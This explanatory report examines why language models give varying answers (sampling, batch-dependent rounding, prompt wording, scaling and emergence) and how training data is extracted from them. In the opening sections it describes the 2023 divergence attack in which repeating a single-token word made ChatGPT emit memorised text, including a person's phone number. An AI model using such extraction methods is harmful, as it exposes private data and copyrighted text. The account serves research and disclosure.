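# Can the Unpredictability of Language Models and the Extraction of Their Training Data Be Understood Systematically?

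## What do unpredictability and training-data extraction mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers set its billions of parameters, or weights, by having it predict how the passages in an enormous collection of documents continue. The finished program can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Two properties of these programs have proved hard to characterize precisely. Their behaviour sometimes surprises even their developers, and some prompts make them reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

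Both properties turned up in one experiment in 2023. On 11 July, Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed while working on something else that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, behaved strangely when a prompt repeated the word "poem" several times. When told to repeat the word forever, the chatbot printed it several hundred times and then produced unrelated text. Some of that text matched existing web pages word for word, and one piece was a real person's email signature, including a phone number. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the research team's own account, the team took nearly three weeks to realize that this was training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported the finding that November in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, after giving OpenAI ninety days to respond. By then, according to 404 Media's *Google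 Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused the prompt when a reporter tried it.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* borrows a distinction from computer security between an exploit, which is one particular way of attacking a system, and the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. Refusing the "poem" prompt blocks one exploit, but two vulnerabilities remain. A language model can diverge, meaning that its output suddenly leaves the instruction for unrelated text, and it can hold training passages in a recoverable form. Filtering prompts doesn't explain either the divergence or the stored text.

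### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes how a model produces a sentence. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have tens of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

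Decoding is the rule for picking the next token from the model's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "She opened the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "door" with probability 0.6, "window" with 0.3 and "letter" with 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "door" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "door" in about six runs out of ten and "letter" in about one.

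Temperature, usually written τ, adjusts how random the draw is. The program divides each score *u* by τ before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A τ below 1 stretches the gaps between scores and favours the leading token, while a τ above 1 flattens them. For the three tokens above, the probabilities come out as follows (rounded):

| Token | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
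|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| window | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| letter | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

At τ = 0.1, the probability of "door" reaches 0.999, so sampling is the same as greedy decoding for most purposes. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers mostly avoid both greedy decoding and plain sampling. Greedy decoding produces generic, repetitive text. Plain sampling produces weird sentences because, although each odd token is improbable, there are so many of them that one is chosen fairly often.

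Small uncertainties also compound over a passage. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, so even if a model very confidently predicts each of fifty tokens at 0.9, the passage has a probability of 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about half a percent. Hardly any specific fifty-token passage should therefore be likely to appear. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) show an exception in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave a Meta model, LLaMA 1 30B, the opening of a well-known sentence from *The Great Gatsby* and published three of its continuations. One is exact, one has a stray space before the full stop, and one garbles the sentence and then names the author. The exact continuation had a calculated probability of over 35 percent. The model had plainly encoded the sentence, even though its output varied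 for the same prompt.

### Base, aligned, open-weight and production models

During pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token in real documents. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.51 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Encoding either a general rule of English or one particular sentence from one document lowers the penalty, so some memorisation is unsurprising.

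A base model has only been pretrained, and all it does is continue text. Developers usually then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on people's preferences between competing answers. The result is an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses some requests. "Aligned" here means that the model went through these training stages, however well they worked. To test a base model's recall, a tester can give it half a paragraph and see how it continues. An aligned chat model begins its output only after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it tends to answer the half-paragraph or decline instead of finishing it.

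Models also differ in what outsiders can inspect. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and compute the exact probability of any passage. Nasr and colleagues distinguish open-weight models whose training data is also public, such as Pythia and GPT-Neo, from those released as weights only. When the data is public, a researcher can check whether a suspicious output was in the training set. Otherwise, the researcher has to search a substitute collection and will miss some matches. A production model is one that a company offers as a service, usually with safeguards and without access to its full probabilities. Outsiders may not be able to control the decoding either. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, documentation from a company that resells access to many models, warns that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature setting, so a tester using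 it through OpenRouter cannot get near-greedy output by lowering the temperature.

### Four senses of "unpredictable"

People call language models unpredictable for several reasons and tend to run them together.

The sense of unpredictability that is easiest to explain is that output varies between runs, because sampling introduces this variation by design. A casino cannot predict the next throw of a die, but it knows the odds. Similarly, if we can inspect a model's probabilities, we can compute what share of its continuations of the *Gatsby* sentence will be exact, even though we cannot predict which continuation the next run will produce.

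Output also varies with wording, even with greedy decoding, because a reworded prompt is a new input with its own distribution. When Nasr and colleagues had ChatGPT repeat "company", it emitted training text 164 times as often as when they had it repeat "know". Changing the repeated word also changes the request slightly, so cases where only the phrasing or layout changes, and not the meaning, are cleaner examples.

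Unpredictability also includes abilities and behaviours that nobody foresaw. ChatGPT had about a hundred million weekly users in 2023, yet the research team knew of no one who had noticed how readily it could emit training data. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that people usually need to predict a measurable indicator, such as the rate of correct or unsafe answers, and seldom the exact output. A model whose every word was known in advance would be of little use. The paper also shows that systems with equal scores can differ greatly in how predictable they are. In its example, six self-driving systems have the same average success rate, 62.5 percent. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's depend on fog, and two systems' failures have no simple pattern. A passenger in the car that struggles with bends can check the map before setting off, while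 a passenger in one of the patternless cars has only the average to go on.

Finally, a behaviour can be unpredictable in the loose sense that nobody can say why it occurs. Nasr and colleagues found that only words consisting of a single token set off ChatGPT's divergence. They could repeat the effect at will and offered a conjecture about the mechanism, but wrote that they could not explain why only single-token words worked. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, likewise write that engineering in the wider field is well ahead of theory, partly because the models are so large and partly because large models show phenomena that small ones lack.

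In practice, either of these senses can apply without the other. An engineer can extrapolate a curve successfully without knowing its cause, and an investigator can fully explain a failure that nobody predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* prioritizes anticipation over explanation, which is sensible for someone deciding whether to send out a delivery robot. But a forecaster who doesn't know why a pattern holds has little warning of when it will stop.

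### Memorisation and extraction

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), written for lawyers, defines memorisation more narrowly than everyday usage does. A model has memorised a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model. Extraction means that a user deliberately gets the model to generate such a copy. Regurgitation means that the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. Memorisation takes place during training, and extraction takes place later, when somebody runs the model.

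A successful extraction therefore shows that the model had encoded the passage, but a failed one may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. For example, when given the openings of long passages that it had already reproduced after divergence, ChatGPT completed only 3.5 percent of them exactly.

People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the prompt when a model reproduces its training data. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and its complaint showed GPT-4 continuing a *Times* article for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI called such prompting misuse. But a prompt that quotes the start of an article does not contain the rest of it, so the rest has to come from the model. This is why an analogy by the economist Tyler Cowen fails. He joked that one could equally sue a toothpick company, since a sufficiently exact measurement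 of a toothpick, suitably translated, spells out any article. In that case, all the information is in the instructions for measuring and translating.

It is harder to say whether that makes the model a "copy". *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) maintains that models do not contain bit-for-bit copies of their training data, but that suitable prompts can induce near-facsimiles. This seems to contradict Cooper and Grimmelmann, though Cooper is an author of both works. The disagreement is mostly about the word "contain". Neither work claims that the weights hold a text file or denies that some passages can be extracted.

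Courts, however, do have to choose. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. They describe a Munich court that found a copy of song lyrics in ChatGPT and an English court that found no infringing copy in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. American courts had not yet faced the question. A measurement of memorisation will not be enough to decide such cases. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) distinguishes claims about the legality of the model from claims about protected material in its outputs, and argues that only some technical signals bear on either. Cooper and colleagues add that a passage that emerges once in thousands of runs can still be evidence of memorisation, but is not evidence that an ordinary user would ever see it.

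Even a model that rarely recites its training data can harm someone's privacy by reciting a single phone number. Memorisation also makes tests of models less reliable. Developers judge a model by its answers to standard questions, and if those questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall rather than reasoning. Gan and colleagues list this contamination among the basic problems of the field. It connects memorisation to unpredictability, because accurate forecasts of a model's ability depend on reliable test scores.

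### A yardstick for systematic understanding

There is no agreed standard for when such behaviour counts as understood. This report uses its own, which has four conditions, and a phenomenon may meet only some of them.

1. There is a definition that two teams would apply alike. The GPT-4 output in the *Times* complaint departs from the article in scattered places. A team that accepts only unbroken exact matches and a team that tolerates a few changes will report different amounts of copying from the same page.
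2. There is a measurement with a known error. If a model recites a passage in two runs out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Two hundred runs out of a thousand narrow that to between 18 and 23 percent.
3. There is a forecast that holds on new cases. With enough freedom a curve will fit any set of past results, so the test has to come from models, prompts or passages that played no part in drawing it.
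4. There is a cause that an intervention has confirmed. Somebody changes the suspected cause, leaves the rest alone as far as possible, and checks whether the behaviour changes too. Gan and colleagues describe one such case, in which researchers suspected that repeated passages in the training data were behind privacy leaks. The researchers removed the repeats and retrained their models, and the risk of leaks fell significantly.

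## Why does the same question get different answers?

A person who asks a chatbot the same question twice may get two different answers. Some of the difference comes from the random sampling of tokens, and some comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which varies with how busy the server is. Changes in the question's wording or layout can also affect the answer. Measuring one of these causes requires keeping the other two constant, which is not done in every study.

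### Sampling

Suppose a model that samples its tokens solves a certain problem in 20 percent of its runs. A single run shows a success or a failure, and neither is a good guide to the 20 percent. Testers therefore average over many runs, or report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For independent attempts with success rate *p*, that chance is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

so ten attempts at this problem include at least one success about 89 percent of the time. (The same arithmetic is one reason why tests that query a model only once undercount the passages it has memorised.)

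The same prompt often gets different outputs even when testers control the randomness in sampling and run an open-weight model on their own hardware. They can control it by fixing the seed, the starting number for the formula that generates the program's "random" numbers, because the same seed always gives the same sequence. They can also use greedy decoding, which needs no random numbers and is usually selected by setting the temperature to zero. In principle, either method should make the output repeatable.

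### Rounding and the size of the batch

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which consists of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. With only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the format has no room for the remaining 3.4. The order of a sum therefore matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme case:

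$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0 \qquad\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

On the left, the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to the huge number. On the right, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The same effect occurs with smaller numbers. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers between −1 and 1 that should add up to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

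Rounding affects language models more than most software because they usually run on less precise numbers. BF16, a common format, uses 16 bits for each number and 7 of those for its digits, so the next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1. FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, gives the same total in both orders.

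A model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token, and their order can change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab makes a good case that the popular explanation for this, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, the order changes because the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) work in parallel and add their results in whatever order they finish. But the forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into next-token probabilities, normally contains no step where the finishing order matters. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives results that agree to the last bit.

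A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together in a batch, whose size varies with traffic. In a large batch, each core adds up its own row of numbers from beginning to end. In a small batch there are fewer rows than cores, so the software splits a row among several cores and then combines their partial sums. This is faster, but it changes the order of the addition. The same request may therefore go through slightly different arithmetic when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

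Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by multiplying one row of a matrix alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products, which could each be as large as a million. Each calculation gave the same result when repeated. The server is deterministic in the same sense, because an identical set of requests gives identical outputs. But customers can't see or control other customers' requests, so the results look random to them.

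These differences would be harmless if one token always led by a wide margin. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two greedy runs of the same question diverge. In the first run, "know" had 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In the second, "have" led "know" by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. From then on the model was continuing two different texts, and nothing makes such texts converge again.

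Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times, so the 992 must have diverged from one another later. Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, and the lab did not check whether any of the 80 answers differed in substance.

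Yuan and colleagues checked whether such forks change test scores. They ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. For the greedy tests they used twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation across the twelve set-ups on AIME'24, a set of thirty competition problems. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with 10 bits for the digits.

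| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in FP16 | Accuracy in FP32 | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems, since each of AIME's thirty problems is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. But researchers compare models on AIME, often from a single greedy run, and a lead of a few points there may come only from the hardware.

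Reasoning models vary more partly because they write more. Yuan and colleagues let them produce up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other models, which gives them many more places where two runs can diverge. They also found that the two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities in a reasoning model's output. FP32 removes most of the variation, though small amounts remain on other benchmarks, up to 0.37 points on a set of easy programming tasks.

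Thinking Machines Lab addressed the cause by rewriting the three operations in the forward pass that involve long sums, so that each adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Its engineers call this property batch invariance. For matrix multiplication, they used one fixed method for all batch sizes, which ran about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's standard library.

Attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens, was harder. Ordinary software splits those tokens into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, so the number of pieces depends on the load. It might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The rewritten version fixes the size of each piece, so it always splits those 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

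With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This result meets the yardstick's fourth condition, that an intervention has confirmed the cause, more clearly than most other findings about language models do.

Batch-invariant software was slower. With the usual software, one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60 percent longer than the usual software. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into optimising its software, so these September 2025 figures probably overstate the slowdown. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a version for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

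Developers who use reinforcement learning have a further reason to want identical arithmetic. In this kind of training, a model generates answers and the training software adjusts the weights according to how well they scored. The usual calculation assumes that the generating program and the training program assign the same probabilities, but rounding makes the probabilities differ slightly. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a training run that did not correct for the difference collapsed partway through. A run with bit-for-bit identical arithmetic went smoothly, but so did one that used the standard statistical correction.

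### How researchers measure sensitivity to wording

Even with greedy decoding and batch-invariant arithmetic, rewording a prompt may change the answer. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity when the new wording or layout keeps the same meaning.

The best-known early figure comes from FormatSpread, a method that Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2023. They varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spaces, and reported the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The largest gap was 76 percentage points, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis that reviews this literature. Because that figure is a maximum, it is a poor guide to the ordinary case. Trying more formats can also widen the gap but never narrow it.

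PromptSensiScore, which Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses every pair of prompts instead of the two extremes. Take *N* questions, each in *m* wordings, and let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\text{PSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{a<b}\left|Y_i(p_a)-Y_i(p_b)\right|}{\binom{m}{2}}$$

For each question, the PromptSensiScore is the share of pairs of wordings in which one succeeds and the other fails. If a model answers a question correctly in nine of twelve wordings, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree, and the question scores 0.41. It would score the same if the model were right in only three wordings, and zero if the model were wrong in all twelve. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model is accurate, and the highest (worst) scores are possible when a model is right about half the time.

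Sadrieh tested four models and found that a single template is rarely the best or the worst across all questions, so these numbers do not give a general ranking of wordings. A phrasing that helps with one question often hurts with another. On average, 54 percent of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the particular example, and the share exceeded 70 percent on two language-understanding tests, ANLI and WiC. This limits the benefit of searching for one perfect prompt. Sensitivity to wording also makes leaderboards less trustworthy. Sadrieh reports that Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on more than 6.5 million test instances and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the order in which the models ranked.

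### Three attempts at an explanation

In 2026, three research groups tried to say why wording matters so much. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from calculus. Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two wordings of the same question, with Δ*h* the difference between them, and let π(*y* | *h*) be the probability of the next token *y*. If the two states lie close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

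$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\;\approx\;\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}\,\Delta h$$

The gradient, ∇, measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the change:

$$\left|\Delta\log\pi(y\mid h)\right|\;\le\;\left\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\right\|\cdot\left\|\Delta h\right\|$$

So two wordings can produce very different probabilities only where the function is steep or the hidden states are far apart.

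Liu and Chu computed both factors for eleven models of up to four billion parameters, using twelve prompt templates and 500 examples from each dataset. In the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the distance between two wordings grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but too little to stop the limit from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moves pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them.

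In that comparison, however, the two distances are on different scales. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length one, so no two vectors could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only if they did not do this for the language models, so part of the growth may come from longer vectors in later layers. The Taylor approximation is also reliable only for small distances. Even when the limit is high, the actual difference in probability may be small.

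Their intervention is stronger evidence. They ran one wording through the model, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the other wording, and let the remaining layers run. In the four-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, the log probability of the correct answer originally differed between wordings by an average of 2.49, a factor of about twelve in probability. Replacing the state three-quarters of the way through the model cut the gap to 0.73, a factor of about two. The effect of wording evidently passes through these states. But copying one run's internal state into another is almost bound to make the two runs more alike, so the test locates the sensitivity without explaining why the states differ.

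Liu and Chu also compared kinds of edit and found that typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces and capitals, then paraphrases. They suggest that this is because a typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. Their results on word order are harder to use because they report in the main text that disordered tokens matter more than synonyms, but report the opposite in the appendix.

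Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at combinations of words instead. They hide some words of a question, record how the model's score for the correct answer changes, and repeat this for every possible subset of words. The interaction effect of a set of words *S* is

$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(x_{S'})$$

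where *v* is the score, measured as log odds, when only the words in *S′* are visible. For two words, this is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. It isolates what the pair contributes jointly, as "green" and "hand" do in "green hand", an idiom for a beginner.

In one example, a model had to choose which animal does not lay eggs from chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template flipped its choice from dogs to chickens. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

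Qin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 50 open models, with templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions reversed their sign. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, which suggests that a model can give a steady answer for unsteady reasons. They also found four things that go with lower sensitivity:

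- fine-tuning on instructions
- a larger number of parameters
- a dense architecture, in which every parameter takes part in every computation, as opposed to a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network
- worked examples in the prompt, with the largest drop usually coming from the first one

All four mainly steady the interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words stay erratic.

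The largest 3 to 5 percent of interactions closely reproduce the model's score. This is more informative than the fact that all the interactions add up exactly to the score, which would be true for any function. The analysis describes which combinations of words change their effect, but does not show what in the network causes the change. Qin and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive because different templates take different routes through the network. This is plausible, but their comparison of architectures does not isolate the effect of routing.

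The largest of the three studies, by number of prompts, is Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They took 12,000 instructions, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, and collected answers to all 132,000 prompts from Qwen-plus, a model from Alibaba. Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, then graded each answer from 1 to 100. Across the 12,000 groups, the mean score and the standard deviation followed the line

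$$\text{mean}=93.60-1.083\times\text{standard deviation}$$

with an *R*² of 0.70. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and infer that good performance and stability share an underlying linguistic cause.

That inference is weak because the scale has a ceiling. If ten versions of an instruction score 93 and the eleventh scores 40, the mean drops to about 88 and the standard deviation jumps from zero to about 15. Occasional failures on otherwise easy tasks would therefore make the standard deviation fall as the mean rises, even without a shared cause. The design also includes only one answer per prompt, so the spread within each group mixes the effect of wording with any variation from sampling and grading.

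It is also unclear which prompts count as the same question. Some of the variants add unrelated background information, and others make the instruction deliberately vague. A worse answer to a vaguer request is not a sign of instability. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, deliberately change the emphasis of their prompts, for instance by directing a model's attention to contradictions between two sentences. If the model then judges more sentence pairs contradictory, it is following the prompt.

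The practical advice from Xie and colleagues holds up better than their law. Stable, high-scoring instructions tended to contain technical terms and explicit directions, such as "validate function parameters" rather than "check the inputs". A program that rewrote prompts this way reduced the variation in scores on code generation by 40.7 percent. The program worked by making requests more specific. This is useful to anyone writing prompts, but it doesn't explain why two equally specific wordings get different answers.

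### Are larger models less sensitive?

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Qin and colleagues found that sensitivity falls steadily with size within a model series. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that the work introducing PromptSensiScore also found larger models more robust. But Sadrieh cites work by Cao and colleagues on Meta's Llama 2 chat models, where the average score rose between the models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the standard deviation across prompts also rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156. The larger model scored 9.38 percent with its worst prompts and about 55 percent with its best.

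Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. When answers are simply right or wrong, wordings can disagree most when accuracy is about one half. If two wordings each succeed independently with probability *p*, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1−*p*), which is 0.18 at an accuracy of 10 percent, 0.50 at 50 percent, and 0.18 at 90 percent. A larger model that improves from 50 to 90 percent will look steadier, and one that improves from 10 to 50 percent will look less steady, even if nothing else about how it responds to wording has changed. The Llama 2 scores lie in the range where improvement leaves more room for spread.

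This can't be the full explanation, because Qin and colleagues measure changes inside the calculation as well as right and wrong answers. Their result is the best evidence that size helps, at least on the multiple-choice questions their study focuses on, but it doesn't show that size will eliminate the problem. Their most stable model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, still had a sensitivity of 1.27 out of a maximum of 2, compared with 1.75 for the least stable. None of these comparisons includes the large production models on sale in autumn 2026, so we don't know how far the trend continues.

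### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Hua and colleagues (2025) object in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the measured sensitivity comes from rigid answer scoring. Many test programs look for an exact letter or phrase, or compare the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". A program that accepts only "B" marks "It must be dogs" wrong, although it is a correct answer to the question about eggs. A new template can therefore lower the score by changing only how the model phrases its answer.

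A medical example from Alkaeed shows that rewording a prompt can change either the format of an answer or its content. The prompt describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and asks for a diagnosis in a fixed format, under the label "answer". With some of the vocabulary changed, the model still diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but put it under the label "My answer is", which a strict scoring program would count as a failure. With the sentence structure changed, the model diagnosed pulmonary oedema, which would fail even under lenient scoring.

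The objection is serious for Liu and Chu, who track the probability of one token, the letter of the correct option. Some of their twelve templates end with "Answer:" or tell the model to reply with a letter, while others end after the list of options. After one of these others, a model may well begin with "The" or "Sure", which makes the letter less probable whether or not the model would have picked the right option. This difference between templates may also account for much of their finding that, in most of the models, the template influences the scores of possible next tokens more than the question does.

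The objection is weaker for the eggs example, where the model switched from one option letter to another after a change of capitals. It also cannot explain the spread that Xie and colleagues found, because their grader judged free-form answers on accuracy, relevance and other qualities. Their variants do, however, have the problems already described. Some sensitivity is therefore real, but its size cannot be determined from the published numbers, including the 76-point gap. A better estimate would need differently worded prompts that request the same thing in the same format, several runs of each, and a grader that recognises a correct answer in any phrasing.

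### What can be removed, and at what cost?

Whoever runs the model can remove the first two causes completely on a given machine. Batch-invariant arithmetic makes the probabilities identical from run to run, and a fixed seed then makes the draws identical too, without the repetitive text of greedy decoding. This makes the service slower, as described above. Agreement between different machines is harder to achieve, because another type of GPU or another software version may still round differently. Computing in FP32 removes nearly all of these differences, but storing the weights in FP32 takes twice the memory of a 16-bit format. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32.

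A customer of a production model can do none of this, and may not even be able to set the temperature, so they can only repeat the question. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several sampled runs and reporting their average with error bars, which multiplies the bill by the number of runs.

Sensitivity to wording can't be turned off in a comparable way, and a model that ignored wording could not follow instructions. People can reduce the sensitivity by adding a worked example or making the request more specific. They can also ask the question in several phrasings and combine the answers, but this requires running the model for each phrasing, and the sensitivity returns when they stop.

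Developers can instead train a model on many phrasings of each instruction. This works less well than one might hope, partly because the phrasings conflict. Sadrieh found that for 57 percent of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these adjustments, which cancels about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh adapted two methods that essentially find the majority direction for each parameter and average only the adjustments that agree with it. In models where all the weights were trainable, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

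## Can a model's abilities be predicted from its size and training?

Before developers pay for a large training run, they want to know what the finished model will be able to do. They can forecast its loss very well. Loss is the average penalty for poor predictions of the next token, and pretraining reduces it. Developers have much more trouble forecasting whether the model will add numbers correctly or pass a law exam.

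### Scaling laws for loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. The resources are the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 conference paper, use the simplest version, in which only the number of parameters *N* varies:

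$$\mathcal{L}(N)=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha<0$$

Developers estimate the constants *c* and α from small models. Suppose α is −0.1 and a model with one billion parameters has a loss of 3.00. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.79, so the formula predicts 2.38 at ten billion parameters and 1.89 at a hundred billion. These points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A developer can therefore train a few cheap models, draw a line through their losses and extend it to predict the loss of an expensive one.

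In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe deviations from such lines as tiny across dozens of models and several orders of magnitude. But they add that parameters, text and compute have to grow together, because a shortage of any one limits the gains from the others. They also say the loss can't fall to zero, since even a perfect model could not always predict which word a writer will choose next.

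### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic contrasted this regularity with sudden jumps in particular abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25 percent. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent.

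Both kinds of behaviour can occur together because the loss is an average over many kinds of text, and three-digit addition is a tiny part of that text. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. They also point out that nobody can list all of a model's abilities in advance, because some go unnoticed until a user happens to type the right request.

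Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name and definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore predict that larger models fail too.

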